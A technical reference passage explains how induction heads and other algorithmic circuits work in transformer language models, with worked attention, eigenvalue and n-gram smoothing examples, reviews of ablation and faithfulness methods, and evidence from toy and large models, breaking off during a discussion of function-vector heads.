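# Induction heads and other algorithmic circuits in small and large language models

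## What a circuit is, and what it means to describe one without human concepts

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Training sets the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes, so no programmer writes the resulting procedure. In the field of mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to recover such procedures from the weights and from the values that pass through the network as it runs. They have done this, at least in part, for a handful of behaviours. For example, many models contain induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make whatever followed it there more probable. Some small networks add numbers by rotating angles. A circuit is the set of parts and connections that together carry out such a procedure.

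The copying rule can be stated with almost no human vocabulary, using only the ideas of sameness and order. Researchers also report finding components whose descriptions depend on human concepts. A component for legal language, for example, makes sense only to someone who knows what law is. No one yet knows how much of a language model's computation is as simple as the copying rule, and any answer depends on what counts as a circuit, how one tests for it, and what a description of it may take for granted.

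### How a transformer predicts the next token

Almost every large language model today is a transformer, the design that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. Transformers process text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. The splits can look odd. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) give the example of the name "Ralph", which is a single token with a space in front but becomes "R" and "alph" without it.

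An embedding matrix assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers whose length runs from several hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer reads the stream and adds its result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and all the layer outputs so far. The stream is a shared channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding the opposite.

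Attention layers alternate with multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and are the only parts of the model that move information between positions. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies each position's vector by a matrix to get the activations of the layer's neurons, applies a non-linear function to each activation, and maps the result back into the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. GPT-2 small, a much-studied OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. GPT-3 has 96 layers.

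After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one number per vocabulary entry, the logits. The softmax function makes these into probabilities:

p(token) = e^(logit of that token) / (sum of e^(logit) over the whole vocabulary)

The model's output probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit exceeds another's by 2, the first token is e², or about 7.4, times as probable.

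Training pushes the model to give high probability to the token that comes next. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and it is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 nats when p is one half, and 10.8 nats when the model spreads probability evenly over 50,000 tokens. Reducing the average loss by 0.1 nats multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by about 1.1.

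### Inside one attention head

From the residual stream at each position a head computes three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. The formula in *Attention Is All You Need* combines them, with one row of each matrix Q, K and V for each position:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Here d_k is the number of entries in each query or key vector. QKᵀ takes the dot product of every query with every key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Without the division by √d_k, the dot products of vectors with many entries would probably grow so large that softmax would hardly respond to small changes, and training would stall. Softmax then turns each row into weights that sum to one. In a language model, a mask also removes every later position so that a token can't draw on later text.

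Take the three tokens "green", "tea", "and", with d_k = 4, and let the query at "and" be (1, 1, 1, 1).

| Source token | Key | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| tea | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| and | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

Suppose this head copies, so that full attention to a token would add 3 to that token's logit. It then adds about 2.0 to the logit of "green", 0.27 to "tea" and 0.73 to "and". If we retrained the head's values so that attention to "green" raised the logit of "leaf" instead, "leaf" would gain the 2.0 and every number in the table would stay the same.

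So where a head attends and what it writes once it attends there are separate matters, and Elhage and colleagues built their analysis on the separation. Write x_i for the residual stream at position i. The QK circuit is the matrix product W_QᵀW_K, which gives the attention score between two positions as x_iᵀW_QᵀW_K x_j (they leave out the √d_k, a constant that the weights can absorb). The OV circuit is the product W_O W_V, which takes the vector at the source position and gives what the head adds at the destination. With A_ij for the attention weight from position i to position j, the head's whole output at position i is

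h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

In a model with a single attention layer and no MLP layers, one can also multiply the embedding and unembedding matrices into these products. Each circuit then becomes a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, or about 2.5 billion entries. The QK table shows which tokens attend to which, and the OV table shows which predictions become more likely as a result.

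The separation causes the model to make certain errors, which are good evidence that the separation is real. A head that attends back to "keep" from both "in" and "at", to predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its OV circuit receives only "keep", not "in" or "at". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this type in their one-layer models. In deeper models the tables are not enough, because earlier layers have already changed the stream from which a later head computes its queries and keys.

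### Circuits and toy models

A researcher can draw a transformer as a graph, with heads, MLP layers and embeddings as the nodes and the flow of information between them as the edges. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. The circuit it describes consists of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small and completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task the paper calls indirect-object identification.

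The nodes can also be smaller than heads and layers, and the choice of node size affects the results. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) automatically extracted circuits for six tasks in five models of two to four billion parameters. With whole heads and MLP layers as nodes, the same parts recurred from prompt to prompt. In the median case, the task's common circuit covered 88.6 per cent of the circuit for a single prompt. But removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own circuit, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points. With single neurons as nodes, the circuits were specific to their tasks, but the median overlap fell to 3.9 per cent. (These figures come from one of two scoring methods, which often picked different parts.) Without an account of what each part contributes, a list of important parts is therefore weak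 evidence about how a model does a task.

That account is easiest to get in a toy model, meaning a network that is very small or learns an artificial task. Researchers study toy models because they can trace all or nearly all of how these networks work. Elhage and colleagues used toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers. They acknowledged that such work can directly explain only a small portion of a large model, because it leaves out two thirds of an ordinary model's parameters.

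### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

The simplest way to test a part of a model is ablation, which means removing the part's output and seeing what the model loses. The crudest version sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts may rely on the output's usual average, so they replace the output with its mean over a set of similar prompts. The mean keeps information that is constant across those prompts, such as that a name is due next, and erases information that varies, such as which name.

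Activation patching gives finer control. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values. The researcher then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replaces a value such as the output of one MLP layer with the saved version, and checks whether the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every layer locates the parts that deal with the landmark. Parts that only register that the text is English, or that it states a location, do not show up, because those features are the same in both prompts.

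The direction of the patch determines what it tests. Replacing a value in the original prompt's run with the one from the altered prompt tests whether the original value is necessary for the behaviour. Copying the original value into the altered prompt's run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Suppose that part C works only when A and B both supply correct input. Restoring A alone does nothing, while corrupting A alone breaks the result, so only the test of necessity reveals A. If either A or B is enough for C, corrupting A alone does nothing, so a researcher who runs only the test of necessity will miss A. Real models have such redundancy in backup heads, which take over part of another head's work when an experimenter disables it.

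Faithfulness measures a whole circuit. One ablates everything outside the circuit and compares what is left with the full model, commonly by the gap between the logits of the right and the wrong answer:

faithfulness = (logit gap of the circuit alone / logit gap of the full model) × 100%

Wang and colleagues found that the gap for their 26 heads was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, a faithfulness of 87 per cent. High faithfulness does not show that a circuit is complete. If a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and either is enough for the task, each scores perfectly alone even though it leaves out half of the mechanism.

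The percentage is also less reliable than it looks. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the same circuit and changed only the method. When they ablated single connections instead of whole heads, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100 per cent. Even under the original settings, scores varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual examples.

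They traced part of the trouble using a small transformer whose exact program they knew in advance. It outputs the proportion of "x" characters so far. One of its connections carries only position information. Replacing its value with one from another prompt leaves the position unchanged, so the connection appears irrelevant by that test. Setting the value to zero removes the position information and breaks the program. Both results are correct, but for slightly different tasks, so a faithfulness score means little unless the method used to measure it is also reported.

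### Why neurons have mixed roles

Superposition is the main obstacle to describing a network by reading off what each neuron responds to. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has neurons. A space of n dimensions has only n exactly perpendicular directions but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones, and a network can give each feature one of these, though the features then interfere somewhat. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon, since rare features are seldom active together. Each neuron in such a network helps represent several unrelated features. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues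 (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found the same pattern in the early layers of language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, where a phrase such as "social security" corresponds to a combination of neurons that each also respond to many other phrases.

### Concept-free descriptions

A concept-free description states what a step does in terms of token identity, position, order or mathematical structure, so anyone can check it without knowing what the words mean. "Concept-free description" is this reference's working term and does not come from the literature.

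The rule "copy the token that followed the last match" describes an induction head without human concepts. Suppose the tokens in the vocabulary are numbered and the current one is 731. Under this rule, the head attends to the position just after the last earlier 731 and raises the logit of the token there. Elhage and colleagues tested this by repeating a sequence of random tokens three times, and found that the heads still attended to the predicted positions. Because the tokens were random, the heads could not have relied on ordinary word statistics, and the test can be run without knowing English.

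"This neuron responds to legal language" is a different sort of claim, because it relies on a human concept. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) shows what testing such a claim involves. Zhang and Ashley searched three open models for signals of 26 factors from trade-secret law, including whether a defendant could have reverse-engineered some information and, as a separate factor, whether the defendant did. They started from legal experts' definitions. One language model wrote the test passages, another labelled them, and a third settled disagreements. A human audit confirmed the labels on 217 of 220 passages. For every factor in every model, they found a single internal feature that ranked passages with the factor above passages without it, with scores from 0.86 to 1.00, where chance gives 0.5. But a simple classifier that used only words and word pairs was also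 close to perfect on the same passages, so it is unclear whether the models represent the legal idea or the vocabulary that goes with it.

More data would not remove this difficulty, because choosing the right contrast cases requires already having the relevant concepts. Gurnee and colleagues describe the problem for a supposed "politician" neuron. If researchers compare its responses to politicians' names and to random tokens, they may find a difference merely because the neuron responds to people. If they use only other people's names for comparison, the neuron may still respond to anything political.

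A single component can be described both with and without human concepts. One entry in the tables of Elhage and colleagues makes "nes" more likely after "K" when "Israel" occurs earlier in the text. Describing this as a relation between three tokens uses no human concepts, but recognizing that the model is spelling out "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament, takes outside knowledge. Entries like this are easy to check one by one, but 2.5 billion of them explain very little. A concept-free description is useful when it is short and covers many cases, as the copying rule does.

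The distinction matters because a person or machine without human concepts could check the copying rule using only token numbers and positions. To check the claim about legal language, they would first have to learn what law is or get the examples labeled by someone who knows.

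## The induction head in two-layer models

Elhage and colleagues found the copying rule by comparing toy models with zero, one and two attention layers. A model with no attention layers predicts the next token from the current token alone. It multiplies that token's embedding by the unembedding matrix, which at best reproduces bigram statistics, or how often one token follows another in the training text. For example, "Barack" makes "Obama" likely. Larger models keep this direct path, which supplies the bigram statistics that their other parts don't capture.

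One attention layer adds rules that link the current token to an earlier one. Elhage and colleagues call these rules skip-trigrams and write them A … B C, meaning that if A occurred earlier and the current token is B, then C becomes more or less likely. In "keep … in mind", for example, an earlier "keep" makes "mind" more likely after "in". Most heads in the one-layer models used much of their capacity for copying, where C is the same token as A. One such rule makes a second "lambda" more likely if "lambda" has already occurred and the text now opens a formula with a dollar sign and a backslash. These rules depend on training statistics about what can plausibly follow the current token, not on what followed it earlier in the same text.

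### The dispute over one-layer models

Elhage and colleagues described a one-layer model as a bigram table combined with several skip-trigram tables, all of which a researcher can read from the weights without running the model. A critic gave a counterexample in which the only possible texts are ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The last letter depends on the first two letters together, and knowing only one of them leaves T and F equally likely. No sum of skip-trigrams can predict the last letter, because each skip-trigram depends on a single earlier token.

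A one-layer model with two heads can solve it. The first head gives B a very large attention score, C and D a score of zero, and A a very negative score. When the text begins with B, the head attends to B and writes nothing. When the text begins with A, the head attends to C or D and writes T for C and F for D. The second head does the reverse for texts that begin with B. This works because attention weights sum to one, so more attention to one token means less to the others. The tables list the scores but do not show this effect.

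Chris Olah, a co-author, accepted the example. He wrote that he knew skip-trigrams compete for attention but had not realized the competition could produce this behaviour. He and the critic still disagreed about method. The critic concluded that nobody can understand a model's weights without knowing what text it receives, since a score matters only relative to the scores of the other tokens present. Olah worried that an explanation tied to one kind of text may fail on another, and he cares most about whether models are safe on unfamiliar inputs. In an informal attempt to measure the problem, bigrams and skip-trigrams described a trained one-layer model only moderately well.

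### How two heads find and copy a token

Two-layer models also contain induction heads. Consider the sequence A B … A, where the model has just reached the second A. For example, a tokenizer may split the name "Dursley" in *Harry Potter* into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" comes up again, A is "urs" and B is "ley".

The circuit needs one head in each layer. The first-layer head is a previous-token head, which attends from every position to the one before it, whatever the tokens are. At B, it attends to A and writes information about A into the residual stream. B's position then holds both B and a record that A came before it.

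The induction head is in the second layer. Its query at the second A matches keys at positions whose preceding token was A. Its keys contain the previous-token head's information about which token came before each position, so the query matches the key at B, one position after the first A. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because an earlier head's output feeds into a later head's keys. (In Q-composition and V-composition, it feeds into the queries and the values, respectively.) The induction head's OV circuit then uses B's own embedding at that position to raise the logit of B.

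In symbols, let e_A and e_B be the embeddings of the two tokens and let P be the OV matrix of the previous-token head. After the first layer, the stream at B is roughly e_B + P e_A. The attention score between the second A and B then contains the term

e_Aᵀ (W_QᵀW_K) P e_A

where W_QᵀW_K belongs to the induction head. The same token appears at both ends. If the matrix between them gives large values for identical tokens and small values for different ones, the head attends wherever the preceding token equals the current one. This is why the circuit still works on random tokens. When there is no earlier match, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has almost no effect.

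Networks trained on an artificial version of the task fit this account closely. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model with one head per layer to recall which label had followed an item in the prompt. They rewrote its weight matrices so that the rows and columns stood for known tokens and positions, and found that each matrix had one dominant diagonal. The first layer's diagonal made each position attend to the one before it. The second layer's diagonal matched the current token with the token the first layer had fetched, and the output layer's diagonal passed on the token the second layer had found.

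They also proved that, in a simplified model that starts from zero weights, training can change only 19 independent quantities, however large the network is. Only three of them became large, one for each step of the induction head. When they held the other 16 at zero during training, the induction head still formed, slightly sooner than when all 19 could change.

### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the key at B's position depends only on B and its position, not on the preceding A, so the query at the second A has nothing to match. One-layer models can still imitate induction for particular words. For example, some heads in the models of Elhage and colleagues attend from the fragment "R" back to the whole word "Ralph" and then predict "alph". This does not extend to arbitrary tokens, because the weights must already link that fragment to that word.

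The obstacle is a matter of size, as Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024). Take a one-layer transformer with h heads, embeddings of m numbers and p bits of precision. To apply the induction rule to every text of length n, it needs

h × m × p = Ω(n)

which means that the product on the left must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text.

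The proof uses the transformer to send messages from Alice to Bob. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob needs one of them, but Alice does not know which. If only Alice can send messages, she must send at least k bits. The proof places her bits at every second position of a text. Bob writes "?" before the bit he needs and 0 before each of the others, and the text ends with another "?". The induction rule looks up the earlier "?" and returns the bit after it, which is the one Bob needs.

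In a one-layer model, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over the whole text. The keys and values at Alice's positions do not depend on what Bob wrote, so she can summarize her part of the average in m + 1 numbers per head. If the transformer solves the task, a message of roughly h × m × p bits therefore lets Bob recover any of the k bits, so h × m × p can't be much smaller than k. Alice can't summarize her part this way in a two-layer model, because the first layer can copy Bob's "?" into the position of the bit that follows it. Two layers can solve the task with a constant number of heads, constant-size embeddings, and precision that grows with the logarithm of n.

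A single layer has even more trouble with repeated lookups, where the model finds the token after the last match, looks for an earlier match of that token, and so on. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that one layer with k heads and no MLP layers can't carry out k + 1 lookups in a row.

### The eigenvalue test

If this mechanism is correct, an induction head's OV circuit should copy, and its QK circuit, combined with the previous-token head, should match identical tokens. Checking directly for copying would mean looking through the 2.5 billion entries of the head's OV table, so Elhage and colleagues summarized such tables by their eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. Here v is a weighted combination of tokens. If λ is positive, attention to that combination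 raises the logits of the same combination. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a head whose eigenvalues are nearly all positive is probably copying. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied.

The test can be wrong about individual tokens. Suppose there are only two tokens and the table is

| | Source: token 1 | Source: token 2 |
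|---|---|---|
| Effect on logit of token 1 | −1 | −5 |
| Effect on logit of token 2 | 2 | 6 |

The eigenvalues are 1 and 4, both positive, yet attention to token 1 makes token 1 less likely. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal (here −1 + 6 = 5), so positive eigenvalues mean that the head copies on average, but not necessarily for every token. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this and treated the test as strong evidence rather than proof.

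They applied the same test to the matching matrix of their two-layer model, and every induction head scored close to the maximum on both matching and copying. The positive sign of the eigenvalues is evidence separate from the strong K-composition they had used to pick out these heads, because a strong connection could also have had negative eigenvalues.

### Causal scrubbing of the simple account

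The eigenvalue test shows that the weights contain the right path, but not how much of the heads' effect on ordinary text comes from it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated this with a method called causal scrubbing. A hypothesis about a circuit implies that certain inputs to each part do not matter. The researcher replaces those inputs with their values from an unrelated text and measures the loss. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict as well as before.

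Redwood's model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLP layers. Two heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads. The researchers tested them on web text, at tokens for which repeating an earlier continuation predicts the next token better than bigram statistics do. The model's loss at these positions was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two heads received a different text from the rest of the model. The researchers then scored each hypothesis by how much of this 0.053 gap it recovered.

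In the simple account, an induction head's queries come from the current token's embedding, its keys come from the previous-token head, and its values come from the embedding of the token it copies. This account recovered only 35 per cent of the gap. The researchers then let the heads use more information, one addition at a time.

| What the hypothesis includes | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
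|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| + average attention of all first-layer heads to the current and previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| + the last three positions, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| + heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| + exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

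The first addition helps because first-layer heads often attend partly to the current token. This changes the token's representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads seem to have adapted to the changed version. The second addition lets the heads use longer matches. In "Dursley", both "D" and "urs" match the earlier occurrence, which is better evidence for "ley" than "urs" alone.

The third addition concerns three first-layer heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Since all the copies have the same embedding, this has about the same effect as attending only to the current token. The last addition deals with irregular behaviour in the previous-token head, which often attends elsewhere when the previous token is a quotation mark, "a" or "an", or when the current token is a full stop or "to".

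So the simple account is right in outline but leaves out most of the detail, at least in this one model. The missing detail concerns only token identity and position, so a description that doesn't refer to concepts is still possible. But that description must include longer matches and a list of special cases, so it is no longer a single short rule.

Elhage and colleagues had also made their own two-layer model look simpler than it was. They measured composition by multiplying the matrices of two heads and taking the Frobenius norm of the product, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. By this measure, the induction heads seemed to take input from only one first-layer head, the previous-token head. Olah later reported a bug in the software, which moved a matrix from one end of the product to the other to save time. This leaves the nonzero eigenvalues unchanged but can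 change the norm, since AB can be zero when BA is not. The resulting measure happened to be high for the induction pattern and to miss other kinds of composition.

The corrected figures still showed strong K-composition with the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also took input from a head that attends to the last several tokens. Olah has since written that the bug led the team to misunderstand the induction heads in this model. He does not think this undermines the general account, since the original paper already said that induction heads could match on more than one token.

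### From copying to counting

When the current token has occurred several times with different continuations, a head can spread its attention over all the matches instead of copying only what followed the last one. This in effect counts how often each continuation occurred.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, studied this case with Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. Every training sequence came from a new chain with its own random probabilities, so the model had to estimate them from the sequence itself. Suppose the current token has already had N continuations, c of them were token m, and there are S possible tokens. The best estimate of the probability of m is then

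(c + 1) / (N + S)

The 1 and S are added because every set of probabilities was equally likely before the sequence was seen. Edelman and colleagues showed by construction that two layers with one head each can compute the plain ratio c/N, which approaches the best estimate as the sequence grows. Their trained models came close to the best possible predictions and had the attention patterns of an induction head.

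The models learned this in stages. They first gave every token the same probability, then used the overall frequency of each token in the sequence, and then switched abruptly to counting pairs (language models trained on ordinary text make a similar jump). Relying on overall frequencies seems to have delayed the switch to counting pairs. Models trained on chains where overall frequencies didn't help learned to count pairs sooner, even when tested on the original chains. *Attention with Markov* reports that one-layer models, which can't form an induction head, often get stuck at predicting from overall frequencies.

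Plain counting has a well-known weakness: any continuation that has not yet occurred gets probability zero. The problem becomes worse when predictions depend on several preceding tokens, because exact matches are then rare. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, showed that an induction circuit can deal with this by giving some weight to partial matches. Their circuit handles sequences in which the next token depends on the previous k tokens, and it gives token m the probability

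p(m) = [e^κ/|V| + Σ_M e^{|β|_M} N_M(m)] / [e^κ + Σ_M e^{|β|_M} N_M]

The symbols have these meanings:

- |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.
- M records a pattern of agreement. For each earlier position, the circuit compares the k tokens before it with the last k tokens of the text. M is the set of places where they agree, with 1 for the most recent token, 2 for the one before it, and so on. The sum runs over all possible patterns, including no agreement at all.
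- N_M is the number of earlier positions with exactly pattern M, and N_M(m) is the number of those that hold token m.
- β_1, …, β_k are the amounts that agreement at each place adds to the attention score, and |β|_M is the total over the places in M.
- κ is the attention score of a special start token. Without a start token, both terms with e^κ drop out.

One example is the sequence A B A B A C A with k = 1 and no start token. The current token is A, so an earlier position matches if the token before it is A. With β = 2, a match has weight e² ≈ 7.39 and a non-match has weight e⁰ = 1.

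| Position | Token there | Token before it | Match? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | B | A | yes | 7.39 |
| 3 | A | B | no | 1 |
| 4 | B | A | yes | 7.39 |
| 5 | A | B | no | 1 |
| 6 | C | A | yes | 7.39 |
| 7 | A | C | no | 1 |

The weights add up to 25.17, of which B has 14.78 (a share of about 0.59), C has 7.39 (0.29) and A has 3 (0.12). Hard counting, which uses only the matches, gives B 2/3, C 1/3 and A nothing. The circuit moves towards hard counting as β grows. At β = 2, its prediction equals a blend of 76 per cent pair counts and 24 per cent overall token frequencies. Older count-based language models used similar blends, called smoothing, usually with proportions fixed in advance. Here the proportions depend on how many matches the text contains.

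Soft matching alone gives zero probability to a token that has not occurred in the text. D'Angelo and colleagues solve this by giving the start token an embedding made up of equal parts of every token, so attention to it raises all tokens equally. In the model of Elhage and colleagues, the start token was a place for the head to attend when it had nothing to copy. If the vocabulary in the example also contains a token D, which has not occurred, then with very large β and a suitable κ the circuit gives B a probability of 3/7, C 2/7, and A and D 1/7 each. The formula (c + 1)/(N + S) gives the same probabilities.

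For longer contexts, the construction uses k heads in the first layer, each copying the token from a different distance back. Some increase in size seems necessary. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) proves, under a technical assumption, that two attention layers with one head each can't match contexts of four or more tokens.

D'Angelo and colleagues then trained transformers, including standard models with MLP layers, on sequences with five possible tokens and k = 2 to see whether they would learn the same method. When the probabilities for different contexts were unrelated, models without a start token spread attention over partial matches, while models with a start token mostly relied on that token. Both came close to the best possible predictions. In a second set of sequences, contexts that ended in the same token tended to have similar continuations. The models then used partial matches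 even when they had a start token, and they predicted better than any method that adds a fixed amount to each count. A version of the circuit in which only β_1 and β_2 could change did as well as the fully trained models.

All these sequences were artificial, so they do not show that induction heads smooth their predictions in the same way on ordinary text. Redwood found that its heads used the last three tokens, which is consistent with soft matching. In the second set of sequences, β_1 was larger than β_2, so agreement on the most recent token mattered more than agreement on the one before it. This fits how the researchers generated the data, but they have not proved that these weights are the best ones.

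## Induction heads in large models, and how much of in-context learning they explain

Elhage and colleagues could find induction heads by reading the weights because their models had no MLP layers. Large models have MLP layers, which make the eigenvalue test much harder to apply. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines induction heads by their behaviour. The paper reports such heads in models with up to 13 billion parameters and proposes that they carry out most in-context learning, the improvement a model gets from material in the prompt without any change to its weights.

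### The prefix-matching test

The test text is a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence. During the repeat, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token the first time. Olsson and colleagues call this prefix matching. It must also raise the logit of the token it attends to, which they call copying.

Later studies mostly score prefix matching alone. If the sequence has s tokens and A_ij is the attention weight from position i to position j, the score is the head's average attention to the right position:

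prefix-matching score = (1 / (s − 1)) Σ_i A_(s+i, i+1), for i from 1 to s − 1

Suppose the sequence 731, 12, 408, 55 is repeated. The second 731 is at position 5, and an induction head should attend from there to position 2, which holds 12. A head that always puts all its attention on the right position scores 1. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) puts the expected score of a random head at about 0.011. In each of eight small open models, the best head scored between 0.869 and 0.978.

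The definition doesn't specify a mechanism, so heads that work in different ways can pass the test. In the two-layer models, a previous-token head supplies the information that the induction head matches. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different method in GPT-2, in which an earlier head attends from the current token to its previous copies and retrieves their positions. The induction head then attends one position later.

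### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 models at many points in training. The small models had one to six layers, and some had no MLP layers. The others had 4 to 40 layers and up to 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. This token-loss difference shows how much the extra 450 tokens of context help prediction.

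In the larger models, the difference stayed below 0.15 nats for about the first 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion tokens it had risen to about 0.4 nats, and it hardly changed after that. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the average loss, which otherwise falls smoothly, showed a visible bump. The small models went through the same change somewhat earlier, at 1 to 3 billion tokens. The difference never jumped in one-layer models, which can't form induction heads.

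The predictions changed as one would expect from copying. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got much better at predicting the last token of "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

This evidence is correlational, and Olsson and colleagues discussed several ways it could mislead. All models trained on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order. Large models also have room for many other pairs of cooperating heads, and if those form in the same window, they could account for more of the improvement than induction heads do.

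After the jump, a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model had nearly the same token-loss difference. The large model predicted better at every position, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, before the measurement begins. So the token-loss difference probably misses much of what makes large models better at using a prompt.

### Smeared keys and ablations

To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads would form more easily. In the "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at each position with the key before it, which gives even a single layer the information about the preceding token that it normally lacks:

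k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns in training. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump in the token-loss difference, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before. The result fits the hypothesis well for small models, but leaves open whether other mechanisms in large models add to the effect or take over later in training.

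The strongest evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" came from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. In small models without MLP layers, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. Removing most other heads increased the difference, because when a model loses some of its ordinary ability to predict a token, copying from context can contribute more.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations on its full-scale models. Each ablation requires a pass over 10,000 examples at every saved stage of training, and larger models have more heads to ablate. The paper rates its evidence as weaker for these models than for small ones.

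| Claim about in-context learning | Small models without MLP layers | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

A handful of heads in the 13-billion-parameter model made the larger claim attractive. One head in layer 21 copied repeated text literally, scoring 0.89 for copying and 0.75 for prefix matching. Another, in layer 7, scored 0.85 for prefix matching and also worked across languages. When a sentence appeared in one language and then in another, this head attended from a word in the second version to the word in the first that corresponded to what should come next. A third head matched lines built on the same template. For "January bird" it attended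 mainly to "April fish", another month followed by an animal, and not to "grey bird". On similar problems, it put about 65 per cent of its attention in the right places.

Olsson and colleagues took these heads as a hint that large models use a looser rule than literal copying, in which a head finds something similar to the current token and predicts something similar to what followed it. If so, a head that only copies random tokens in the test could do much more on real text. Olsson and colleagues claimed only that a few examples made this plausible.

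### Induction heads against function-vector heads

Most people who speak of in-context learning mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several examples of a task, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", and the model must complete the last one. Olsson and colleagues instead chose the token-loss difference because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples demonstrate. They studied 12 open models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find the function-vector heads, they

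1. averaged each head's output over many prompts that demonstrate the same task;
2. shuffled the answers in the examples, so that Greece might go with Beijing and the prompt no longer showed the task;
3. replaced the head's output on the shuffled prompt with the average from step 1 and measured how much more probable the right answer became.

A head that scores high on this test can partly restore the task by itself. The test requires a set of tasks with known answers, whereas the prefix-matching test needs only random numbers.

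The induction heads and function-vector heads hardly overlapped. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2 per cent on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was between 5 and 15 per cent. But the scores were related, since the top heads on one typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other.

This relation makes a simple ablation misleading. The 10 per cent of heads with the highest induction scores probably include some of the best function-vector heads, so a researcher who removes them all may blame induction for damage that comes from losing the function-vector heads. In their first experiments, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. They then repeated the ablations with what they call exclusion. When they removed induction heads, they spared the top 2 per cent of function-vector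 heads, and vice versa.

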